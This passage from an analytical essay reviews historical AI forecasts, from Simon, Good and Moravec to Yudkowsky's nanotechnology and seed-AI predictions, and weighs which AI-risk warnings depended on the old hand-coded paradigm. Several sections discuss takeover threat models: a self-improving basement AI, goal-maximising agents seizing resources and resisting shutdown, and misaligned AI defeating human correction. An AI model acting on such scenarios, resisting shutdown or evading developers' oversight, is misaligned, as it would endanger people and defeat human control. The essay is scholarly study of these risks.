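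The computer champion arrived in May 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. People had written Deep Blue's rules by hand, as they had for earlier programs, and grandmasters had helped tune how it scored positions. It is therefore doubtful that chess took so long because hand-written symbolic programs were the wrong paradigm, which is the usual diagnosis. Deep Blue's great advantage over the programs of the 1950s was speed, which let it look ahead an average of seven moves for each side.

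*When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), gives the figures. The first full chess program ran in 1958 on an IBM 704, which executed less than a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS. Going from 1 MIPS to 3 million takes between 21 and 22 doublings. According to Moravec, computer capacity doubled about every two years after the war, so a forecaster in 1957 who had known how much computing power was needed would have predicted a computer champion in about 2000. Ten years allowed only five doublings, a 32-fold gain. Correcting the assumption about computing power therefore accounts for nearly the whole delay.

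Simon and Newell could hardly have known the requirement, and they hoped to avoid it by making programs choose moves more as people do. Deep Blue's designers didn't try to imitate human thought. Deep Blue's victory also undermined a belief that had made chess seem so important. According to a history that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of early AI forecasts, the first researchers thought that whoever understood great chess would have found the core of human intelligence, but the machine's skill at chess was of no use for anything else.

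Simon made his other famous forecast in 1960 and repeated it in a 1965 book, saying that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so people could keep jobs that machines were able to do, just as a lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still do better to hire one. The context shows that Simon expected the workplace to change much less than the quoted sentence suggests, but it doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do.

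That claim did fail because of the paradigm, and a critic said so before the date passed. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess its AI work, which Newell and Simon led. Brey (2001) reports the verdict: their programs could solve certain kinds of problem, but were completely on the wrong track as an attempt to simulate human intelligence. In the published report, Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, named three things that people do and such programs left out:

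- Fringe consciousness: being dimly aware of things outside the focus of attention, as when a chess player senses that one side of the board is weak before working out why.
- Telling the essential from the accidental, so as to ignore most of the facts in a situation.
- Tolerating ambiguity, as when a listener understands a sentence that has several possible meanings.

Dreyfus thought early successes had misled researchers into believing that hard intellectual tasks were just more complicated versions of easy ones. If they were, more rules would eventually have been enough. In his view, tasks that needed the three missing abilities required computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the only model was the brain.

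Muehlhauser had expected the report to be poor, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Its conclusion about computers has held up less well. Today's language models run on digital computers and can handle a good deal of ambiguity. Unlike Newell and Simon's programs, which followed rules that somebody wrote, they learn from examples. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the time. On that reading the report was right about that style of programming, but a reader in 1965 could easily have taken it to mean that no digital computer would ever do these things.

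Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a similar criticism. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a computer in which no single component had an easily described job. Two years later he called simulated networks of nerve cells an important line of research, but expected no spectacular results from them for a decade or two. He thought the problem of machines getting smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

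Simon's dates were hopeful forecasts, so their failure doesn't discredit any warning. The shift from symbolic programs to trained networks changed what there was to worry about. Engineers can read and correct a hand-written rule, but nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows, so developers have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned. Someone who had judged the danger in 1965 from symbolic programs would have had to reassess it, and might well have become more worried.

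### Good: a date and a warning in one paper

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is the classic source for the idea that AI might improve itself. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultra-intelligent machine" early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, and he expected it to use a very large artificial neural network. His argument about what would follow has five steps.

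| Step | Does it need the date? | Does it need a neural network? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine. | No, any century will do. | No, but some method must work. |
| 2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. | No | No |
| 3. So the machine could design better machines than people can. | No | No |
| 4. This leads to an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind. | No | Perhaps: some designs may be easier to improve than others. |
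| 5. The machine is the last invention people need make, if it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. | No | Partly: how to make a machine docile depends on how it works. |

None of the steps uses the date, so the missed date did not refute the argument. A reader in 1965 might have been 90% sure that such a machine was possible, and thought that if so it had a 60% chance of arriving by 2000. When none had arrived by then, that reader should have lowered the 90% to 78%, which affects only step 1.

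Good allowed that the neural network might be a mistake. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The choice of method matters most for controlling the machine. Good expected to teach it by reward and punishment, much as one teaches a child, so that its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning in advance. But a machine taught this way may learn something its teachers didn't intend, and the paper does not explain how they would find out.

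The fourth step is the weakest. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but this depends on how quickly each machine can design the next. Suppose the first redesign takes two years. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into four years. If each takes one and a half times as long, because the easy improvements come first, the tenth alone takes 77 years. Good gave no argument for the first pattern over the second. He did address the step from ordinary to extraordinary intelligence, in reply to a television speaker who had said there was no point in building a machine as clever as a person, since people can already have children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. That was a guess, and critics could have challenged it as easily in 1965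 as in 2000.

The fifth step states a condition and doesn't predict disaster. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had written that the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". One can accept this whether the machines come in 1978 or 2078. The date does matter to the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper, which says that survival depends on building the machine early. People got through the century without one, which is slight evidence against that claim. Many who cite Good on the intelligence explosion would now say that building the machine too early is the greater danger.

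Good's other dates, which Muehlhauser collected from the original texts, were more precise and did worse. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1970 about 1994, give or take ten years. All three dates, given within eleven years, were too early, and a forecaster with that record deserves less trust about the next one.

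Good had roughly the right paradigm, but he was much too optimistic about hardware. He described a highly parallel neural network that was highly skilled with language, which roughly describes a modern language model, although modern models learn first by predicting text and don't contain the tiny radio transmitters he proposed for connecting the neurons. He thought that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses a second by 1980, but commercial processors reached that speed only around 2000.

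Good also saw that money was short. Simulating every neuron in a brain might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars a neuron, and he doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million, less than a three-hundredth of that at the exchange rate of the time. Then in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for research on them almost disappeared. Shortages of computing power and money therefore explain much of the miss, but this diagnosis is made in hindsight. Nobody knows whether a well-funded laboratory in 1970 would have found methods for training large networks.

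### Moravec: the hardware came

Moravec thought AI researchers were underestimating how much computing power they needed. John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) argued that the machines were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at seeing and hearing. He compared AI to aviation, where inventors needed very clever designs only when their engines were weak: "With enough power anything will fly." He believed engineers could close the gap in ten years, and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade".

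The 1980s passed without such a machine, but his idea went untested because AI researchers never got the computing power. Moravec later showed that their programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers became far cheaper over that period, and researchers used the savings to buy more machines for more people. The 1978 forecast depended on a large, well-funded project, and nobody paid for one.

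In the book *Mind Children* (1988) Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood what it did and had written computer programs to do something similar. The 1998 paper gives the reasoning in a revised form:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
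3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

*Mind Children* had put the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the book compared the retina and the brain by number of neurons, and that he later switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger. In the book, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. In the 1998 paper, he expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within about a decade and cheap machines to reach the paper's higher figure in the 2020s.

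The hardware arrived on time or early. Several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 trillion in 2005. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 reached 10 trillion in about 2017 and passed 100 trillion a few years later, counting the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Graphics cards are more specialised than the computers Moravec had in mind, but modern AI runs on this kind of chip.

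No machine in 2005 could do what a person can, but Moravec hadn't predicted that one would. He thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million computer to imitating one person when human labor was so cheap, and in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that the first machines to rival human intelligence would arrive in about 2050. His later dates for such machines have therefore not passed. But his forecasts rested on a premise that can be tested. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) writes that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". If computing power alone set the pace, laboratories with supercomputers in 2005 should have had systems far closer to human ability than they did.

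An error in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power cannot explain the gap. Anders Sandberg, one of the commentators on the 1998 paper, made a rough count of signals between groups of neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. At the yearly doubling that Moravec observed in the late 1990s, a factor of a hundred adds less than seven years. Supercomputers passed Sandberg's figure too, around 2011, but there was still no such machine.

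The mistake was to infer ability from hardware, as the economist Robin Hanson suspected at the time. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that Moravec's best examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that researchers already thought needed more computing power. Many researchers had chosen other fields, where they believed the obstacle was a lack of knowledge in their programs, and faster chips alone would not supply that knowledge. Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's view, one should sack most AI researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest.

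Moravec worked through the suggestion. With 1,000 researchers using ordinary workstations, human-level AI would come in year 20, when a workstation became powerful enough. With ten researchers and a $10 million machine each, the hardware would be powerful enough in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. This conceded most of Hanson's point, because it made finding good methods a separate requirement that might take longer than the hardware. Another commentator, Dan Clemmensen, guessed that suitable hardware was already affordable in 1998 and that human-level AI was therefore "'merely' a small matter of programming".

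Moravec was right about a lot. After 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, and software that read handwriting, recognised speech and steered vehicles improved along with it. He also expected large computers to train programs on examples and then copy the results into smaller machines, as developers do today. But his estimate covered only the computing power needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast estimated the computing power needed for training, but it erred in the other direction, and its date for AI was too late.

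Moravec's error made some dates too early, but it also gives a little support to the fear of a fast takeoff. If ability simply followed hardware, AI would improve about as steadily as chips do, and people would have years of warning before it matched them. But methods can lag behind hardware by decades, so plenty of computing power might already be available when a new method is found, and progress could then be sudden. The error has no bearing on whether alignment is hard.

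### What surveys of old forecasts found

Three cases may not be typical, so several researchers have looked for patterns in larger collections of predictions. The best-known study, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and the study reduced each to a single year. The experts' dates differed from one another by decades, and they looked much like those of non-experts and those of old predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters choose a date just before their own death.

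AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reviewed these findings in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015). It says the similarity between experts and non-experts is in doubt because of errors in the analysis. Even if the similarity is real, it might only mean that non-experts get their dates from experts. AI Impacts agrees that many of the forecasts must be wrong, since they differ by a century or so, but notes that the whole collection could still be informative. It estimates that the typical forecast may be about two decades too early because optimists are more likely to become experts in AI. People with early dates are also more likely to announce them, which may add somewhat less than a decade to the error.

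These biases are a good reason to move a volunteered date later. They explain little about why a particular forecast failed, because a database of this kind records the year but usually not the assumptions behind it. Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Good's guesses in 1959, 1962 and 1970 were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead, and in the late 1970s Moravec thought a supercomputer with the power of a brain was about 20 years away. All of these fit the pattern Armstrong and Sotala found, yet Simon had the wrong paradigm, Good expected too much of hardware and funding, and Moravec's hardware figure was about right. Someone who knew only the dates could not tell these cases apart or work out which had any bearing on danger.

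The collection is also narrower than it looks. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of the forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The futurists included Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose forecasts between 1999 and 2008 are another case of the wrong paradigm. Only five of the 65 came from the first AI scientists, too few to show what the early field as a whole believed.

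Muehlhauser found that later writers exaggerate the early optimism about AI, though it was real. Most early AI papers gave no timescale. The most extravagant quotation of the period comes from a 1970 Life magazine article, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. Outsiders could also be skeptical. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" when McCarthy and Minsky argued their case to him in 1961.

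The best evidence of what the field believed is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and they were wrong. Another 32% said 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, said more than 50 years, meaning after 2022, and that forecast has not been proved wrong.

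## Yudkowsky's forecasts of 1999 to 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and researcher, has done as much as anyone to spread the idea that AI could kill everyone. In 2000, when he was 20, he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. At that time he feared nanotechnology and hoped that AI would arrive early enough to save people from it. By 2008 he saw AI itself as the main danger and had a detailed picture of how it would arrive. That picture turned out to be wrong, which weakens the warnings that relied on it more than those that did not.

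### Nanotechnology by 2010

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular nanotechnology as tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, including more machines. In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that this technology would arrive "no later than 2010". He also thought it a "virtual certainty" that somebody would deliberately misuse a technology able to destroy the planet. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) reads this as a forecast of human extinction by default. A MIRI employee who replied to him thought Yudkowsky might have meant only that some misuse was certain.

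In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) estimated that, if progress continued at its current rate, nanotechnology had a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015 and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He had put the midpoint at 2012, but recent breakthroughs made him think it might be 2010 or earlier. He set 2010 as the deadline for building a superhuman AI, and preferred 2005, so that it would exist before nanotechnological weapons did. Without a special effort, he expected AI in about 2020. In case the AI came too late, he proposed designing space stations where a few people could survive a war fought with nanotechnology.

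Nobody has built such machines. The forecast gave at most a 5% chance to dates after 2020, so this was a confident miss. Suppose a reader had thought Yudkowsky 70% likely to be a careful forecaster, and suppose an overconfident forecaster's 95% ranges fail half the time. Under the earlier reliability formula, this one miss lowers the chance that he is careful from 70% to 19%.

Yudkowsky was extrapolating from laboratory feats. Researchers could already move single atoms with a probe, and IBM had spelled its name in xenon atoms. But these feats used a large instrument to move a few atoms, while molecular manufacturing would need machines that place trillions of them unattended. He also relied on Drexler's predicted dates of 2013 or 2015, which he moved a few years earlier. Other enthusiasts made the same mistake for longer. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think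 tank, carried a 2005 statement by nanotechnology specialists who still thought general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years.

The warning was that if people could build any structure they liked, some would build terrible weapons. The missed date doesn't refute that, as the MIRI employee pointed out. But Yudkowsky was using the warning to decide what to do with his life, so the date mattered a great deal. The miss also bears slightly on AI danger, because in his later scenarios a superhuman AI gains physical power by inventing nanotechnology. If nanotechnology is harder than he thought, the AI would need longer or would have to find another way.

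### A mind written by hand

*The Plan to Singularity* also described how to build the AI. Yudkowsky wanted volunteers to write a new programming language called Flare, and then a general architecture for minds called Aicore. Companies would use the results as programming tools, and their money and ideas would speed up the work. The end product would be a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gains to redesign itself again. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done original work in games and chip design. He concluded from Lenat's papers that designing a mind mainly took "the ability to grit your teeth and write the features".

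Yudkowsky considered and rejected the idea that a mind is a few simple principles plus a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. A modern language model fits that description fairly well, since it comes from a fairly short training program, an enormous amount of computing power and a large share of everything people have written.

Yudkowsky at first thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, so the plan needed a whole industry. But in a note added after the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might let a private team build one.

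In January 2001 a reader on a mailing list remarked that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, gave four reasons:

1. He had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, so humanity would not have to pool its machines.
2. Nerve cells fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in one massively parallel step what a fast chip can do as a sequence. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude.
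3. Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and so to a lesser extent had cognitive science and commercial AI.
4. He had stopped asking how absurd it was to expect a state pension, and had started asking when he would need to do things if he wanted to do them before the Singularity.

The fourth reason replaces the most likely date for AI with the date by which one ought to be ready, which is usually earlier, so it isn't evidence about when AI will come. The second reason could account for most of the change. Three or four orders of magnitude is 10 to 13 doublings of computing power, which took 10 to 13 years at the yearly rate Moravec saw in the late 1990s and 20 to 27 years at the older rate of one every two years. Adding those years to 2008 gives a date between 2018 and 2035. That range looks fairly reasonable now, but the plan would still have failed, because no amount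 of computing power would have made this design work.

The same year, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". This forecast also missed, but he had called it only a guess, so he was less confident in it than in his nanotechnology forecast. He was more confident about the tools. In the 2001 documentation for the programming language Flare, he or a colleague promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. The writer Gwern Branwen, who followed the project at the time, recalls thinking the idea ludicrous and says that almost no work went into it. Yudkowsky also wrote a long paper on the architecture of minds in 2002. In 2005 he still expected a successor to its theory to let a few brilliant people build an AI, though he soon conceded that the paper's own theory was no use for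 that.

The wrong paradigm explains this miss well. Yudkowsky had written down the assumption in advance, and we can check it separately from the date. Trained networks learned to handle language and images, while nobody has built anything important on his designs. But he also trusted those designs too much. His estimate of 2020 came from looking at the whole field. He replaced it with 2008 mainly because he believed he had found the answer himself, and the forecast got worse. One of his defenders in the discussion of Garfinkel's post argued that 2020 was a good guess for 1999, when most people would have given almost no chance to AGI in the 2020s. That may be true, but it doesn't justify his change to 2008.

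### A brain in a box in a basement

By 2008 Yudkowsky had disowned his early writing and was warning that a superhuman AI would be a catastrophe unless its makers first solved alignment. That year he debated the speed of takeoff with Robin Hanson on a blog. Hanson opened by imagining a company, UberTool, that expects its costs to fall so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered, in a post reprinted in the book of the debate, that it would need something on the scale of the invention of brains.

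Yudkowsky thought AI was on that scale. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario, in which a small programming team combines published research with some deep insights of its own and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion follows. When Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded right only for the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. Before that, he expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, and then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude.

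Garfinkel, relying on rough notes from a reading of the debate some years earlier, listed four main arguments for this scenario, all of which he thought weak:

- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
- The brain doesn't look very complicated next to a computer operating system.
- People can do science and chimpanzees can't, although the two brains have mostly the same architecture.
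- Natural selection is a simple process, and it produced the human mind.

These are reasonable arguments that the design of a mind could be short, but they give little reason to think that a mind could be trained or run without much computing power. As Garfinkel notes, a human-level program could fit into ten million lines of code and computing power could still be the bottleneck. The comparison with chimpanzees is also ambiguous, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's as well as slightly different in design.

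Yudkowsky gave hardware little weight on principle. In an undated statement on his website, he writes that the Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The leading developers' training runs have since grown to need more machines than a basement could hold. The MIRI employee, who defended him on most points, conceded that Yudkowsky had underestimated the computing power that AGI would need and overestimated the importance of an AI improving itself, because he had thought clean, understandable methods too likely and messy, brute-force methods too unlikely.

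People who know the debate well still disagree about whether Yudkowsky or Hanson did better. Hanson had argued that progress would depend on computing power and content, meaning knowledge or data, and would be spread across many organisations. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks the world has looked more like Hanson's picture, because progress has been continuous and hasn't depended on one small group, though Hanson's dates for AI look bad. Branwen is amazed that anyone could credit Hanson, who had expected many specialised systems. Deep learning turned out to use very simple programs, a few dozen lines long, that take over one field after another when developers scale them up. Hanson had also praised Cyc, Lenat's later attempt to enter common sense into a computer by hand, which is now a clear dead end.

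Branwen is right about the software, but Yudkowsky expected that the basement team would not need to scale up. His forecast about who would build powerful AI, and with what, was wrong for the systems that exist today. His forecast that the last stretch would be sudden hasn't been tested yet.

### Which warnings needed the old picture

The takeoff claim depended most on the assumption that AI would be written by hand. If an AI consists of source code and can understand that code, it can rewrite itself in an afternoon without more hardware. A language model can't improve itself that way. Its abilities are stored in billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and making a better version takes a new training run on thousands of chips. An AI that does research could still speed up progress greatly, but this would most likely happen at a large company with many chips, and experiments and training runs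 would slow it down. The failure of the old paradigm is therefore strong evidence against a takeover by a small unknown team, but weaker evidence against some kind of fast takeoff.

Writers disagree about how much of the case for AI danger depends on a fast takeoff. Garfinkel argues that the early case was built around one, and he cites a 2016 summary in which Yudkowsky listed rapid gains in capability, or large differences in capability, among the premises. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it hardly matters whether AI takes a week or four years to go far beyond people, because either is too quick for a safe response. The difference seems to matter more than that, because four years would leave time to observe failures in weaker systems and to pass laws. It would also let rival developers catch up, and the early scenarios were so hopeless because they involved a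 single AI that nobody could oppose.

A second group of arguments, about coherence, has a different problem. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. If it will pay a penny for each swap it likes, a trader can repeat the same three swaps until it has no money left. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences avoid this and a few other kinds of inconsistency behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. Yudkowsky opened an introductory talk in 2016 with an argument of this kind. Listeners could easily conclude that any sufficiently intelligent AI will single-mindedly maximise something, and will therefore seize resources and resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

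The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't follow, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that scores those twitches highest, so the theorem alone gives no basis for predicting whether an AI will seize resources. Shah has more sympathy for another version of the argument: people will build AI to get things done, this probably works best with separate beliefs and goals, and a system with bad goals of its own would then be dangerous. Habryka thinks Yudkowsky meant something like this all along, and that the argument's real force comes from competition and efficiency.

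None of this requires hand-written AI, but how an AI is built changes the evidence about its goals. A programmer who writes a utility function into an AI has made it a maximiser by design. With a trained network, researchers have to find out by experiment whether it has stable goals or a bundle of habits that vary with the situation.

The change of paradigm does not affect the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a capable system can have any goal and that intelligence doesn't by itself bring kindness. Yudkowsky did not believe this at first. In a mailing-list exchange of December 1998, he argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. *The Plan to Singularity* still takes Yudkowsky's earlier view, since its seed AI improves itself to the point "where it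 can decide what to do next". The early dates can't have rested on a thesis that Yudkowsky had not yet accepted, so their failure is not evidence against it. The thesis is also weak on its own, because it concerns which goals are possible and not which ones developers will produce.

The claim that alignment is hard doesn't depend on AI being hand-written either, but the hard part has changed. Yudkowsky originally worried that programmers would have to state human values exactly, and that a small mistake could be fatal. Language models have made part of this easier, because training on human writing teaches them a great deal about what people want. But a model can know what people want without acting on it, and nobody can work out a trained network's aims by inspecting its numbers. Branwen argues that Yudkowsky always thought learning systems could work and expected them to be especially hard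 to make safe. If so, the success of deep learning strengthens his warning. Garfinkel had the impression that Yudkowsky also expected such methods to be less powerful than logical ones, and the MIRI employee's concession supports that impression.

### How much to defer to Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay in which he treated humanity's chances of surviving AI as close to nil and urged people to "die with dignity", by which he meant working to improve the odds anyway. The essay frightened many readers. Garfinkel replied in June. He thought the danger from AI might deserve more attention than any other threat to human existence, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He argued only that Yudkowsky's estimate should count for no more than that of any other smart person who has thought about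 the subject for a long time.

Garfinkel's evidence was a list of dramatic, overconfident predictions by Yudkowsky. He considered the nanotechnology prediction and the plan to build AGI by about 2010 clear failures, and he also listed the basement scenario. He added that Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments for AI danger, including the one from coherence, as nearly decisive when they had large gaps. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in those years. Garfinkel also wrote that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had not publicly taken account of this record.

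Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and thought a full review would give a better impression. He noted that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he finished the essay on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky hadn't had time to check the post, and Garfinkel put the chance that something in it would need correcting at roughly even. Garfinkel kept the early examples because Yudkowsky's belief in 1999 closely resembled his belief in 2022. Both times, Yudkowsky thought a new technology was about to kill everyone, and few others agreed.

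Habryka thought this was about as fair as attacking someone for a high-school essay. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and Habryka was sure he could find crazier opinions in the youth of any leader of effective altruism, the movement most of the post's readers belonged to. Another commenter answered that disavowing an opinion doesn't remove a bad prediction from the record. That is true, but someone who has understood a mistake is less likely to repeat it. Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about his early errors, though Garfinkel read them as explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about alignment, which is a different mistake from being too sure about dates.

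Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that people who open up a new field will be wrong a lot, and that those with spotless records have mostly never said anything bold. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but he would correct for that and then take the general direction of Yudkowsky's views very seriously. For example, Ngo supposes that Yudkowsky assigns a 90% probability to the few claims on which his research depends, and that Ngo assigns them 10%. If Ngo halves Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, then gives the result 30% of the weight and his own 10% the rest, the combined probability is about 20%. By this reckoning, the exact degree of Yudkowsky's overconfidence makes little difference.

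Shah replied that it makes an enormous difference to anyone choosing between causes. If AI is 50% likely to kill everyone, work on preventing a deadly pandemic keeps half its value. If the figure is 99.99%, a number Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, the work matters in only one future out of 10,000. Another commenter guessed that the true figure was nearer 95%, which would leave a twentieth of its value. Shah and Ngo were partly answering different questions. A researcher looking for ideas can borrow Yudkowsky's and ignore his percentages, as Ngo suggests, but a donor needs the percentages to decide which cause to fund.

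Branwen and others argued that Garfinkel had left out Yudkowsky's greatest success, his early warning about AI danger. Almost nobody took the danger seriously in the 1990s, but by 2022 whole institutes were studying it. Garfinkel agreed that this counted in Yudkowsky's favour but didn't think it made his numbers reliable. Suppose someone in 2020 had put the chance of a nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates, though not to anything like 50%. That person would have noticed something important but would probably still have been overconfident.

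One commenter wondered whether the lack of an extinction counts as evidence at all, since nobody would be alive to observe one. Another gave the example of a friend who is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with an even chance of exploding each minute. If twelve hours pass without an explosion, the second commenter argued, you should certainly trust your friend less about bombs. The first commenter conceded the point but still had some doubts. The question hardly matters for nanotechnology, because the technology failed to appear as well as the disaster.

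In a comment after the discussion, Garfinkel admitted that the post hadn't adequately supported its main conclusion. It gave reasons to distrust Yudkowsky's estimates but didn't weigh them against the reasons to trust him, such as his many years of work on the subject. Garfinkel would also have qualified or dropped the example about coherence. He still held that being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of how likely it is, and that the record suggested a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He had the impression that such predictions had guided Yudkowsky's work "at each stage" of his career. Habryka correctly objected that the only two clear failures came from the same very early stage. The later examples depend on arguments that are still going on.

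The post therefore gives readers good reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but hardly any to discount arguments they can examine directly. Even some of his strongest defenders in the discussion advised against adopting his percentages.

### Easy and hard predictions

Yudkowsky later stopped giving dates, and once called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that when a technology is physically possible, people can often predict that somebody will eventually build it, as some did with aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets to the Moon. Predicting when has proved much harder. They therefore don't say when superhuman AI will come, but they predict that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, it will kill everyone.

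The distinction is sound, and it is a good answer to critics who think a missed date refutes the danger. But it is no defense against the charge of overconfidence, because Yudkowsky was wrong about what would happen as well as when. He misjudged how people would build powerful AI and how much hardware they would need, and he wrongly expected his own designs to work.

The historical examples are also all successes. Physics probably allows nuclear-powered airliners and cities on the sea floor, but nobody has built them. Drexler's nanotechnology may belong on the same list. Yudkowsky could still say that physics permits it and that only the date was wrong, and nothing observed in his lifetime would have to contradict him, so a prediction that is easy in this sense can be of very little use.

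Most importantly, "somebody will build superhuman AI" and "it will kill everyone" are different kinds of prediction. The first is like predicting aeroplanes. The second requires that somebody builds the AI, that its aims conflict with human survival, that developers fail to notice or correct this, and that people lose the struggle that follows. If these four conditions are independent and each is 95% likely, the probability of all four is 81%. For that probability to reach 95%, each would have to be almost 99% likely. Yudkowsky would probably reply that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. That may be true, but only arguments about alignment could show it, and the distinction between easy and hard predictions adds nothing to them.

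### Could the basement come back?

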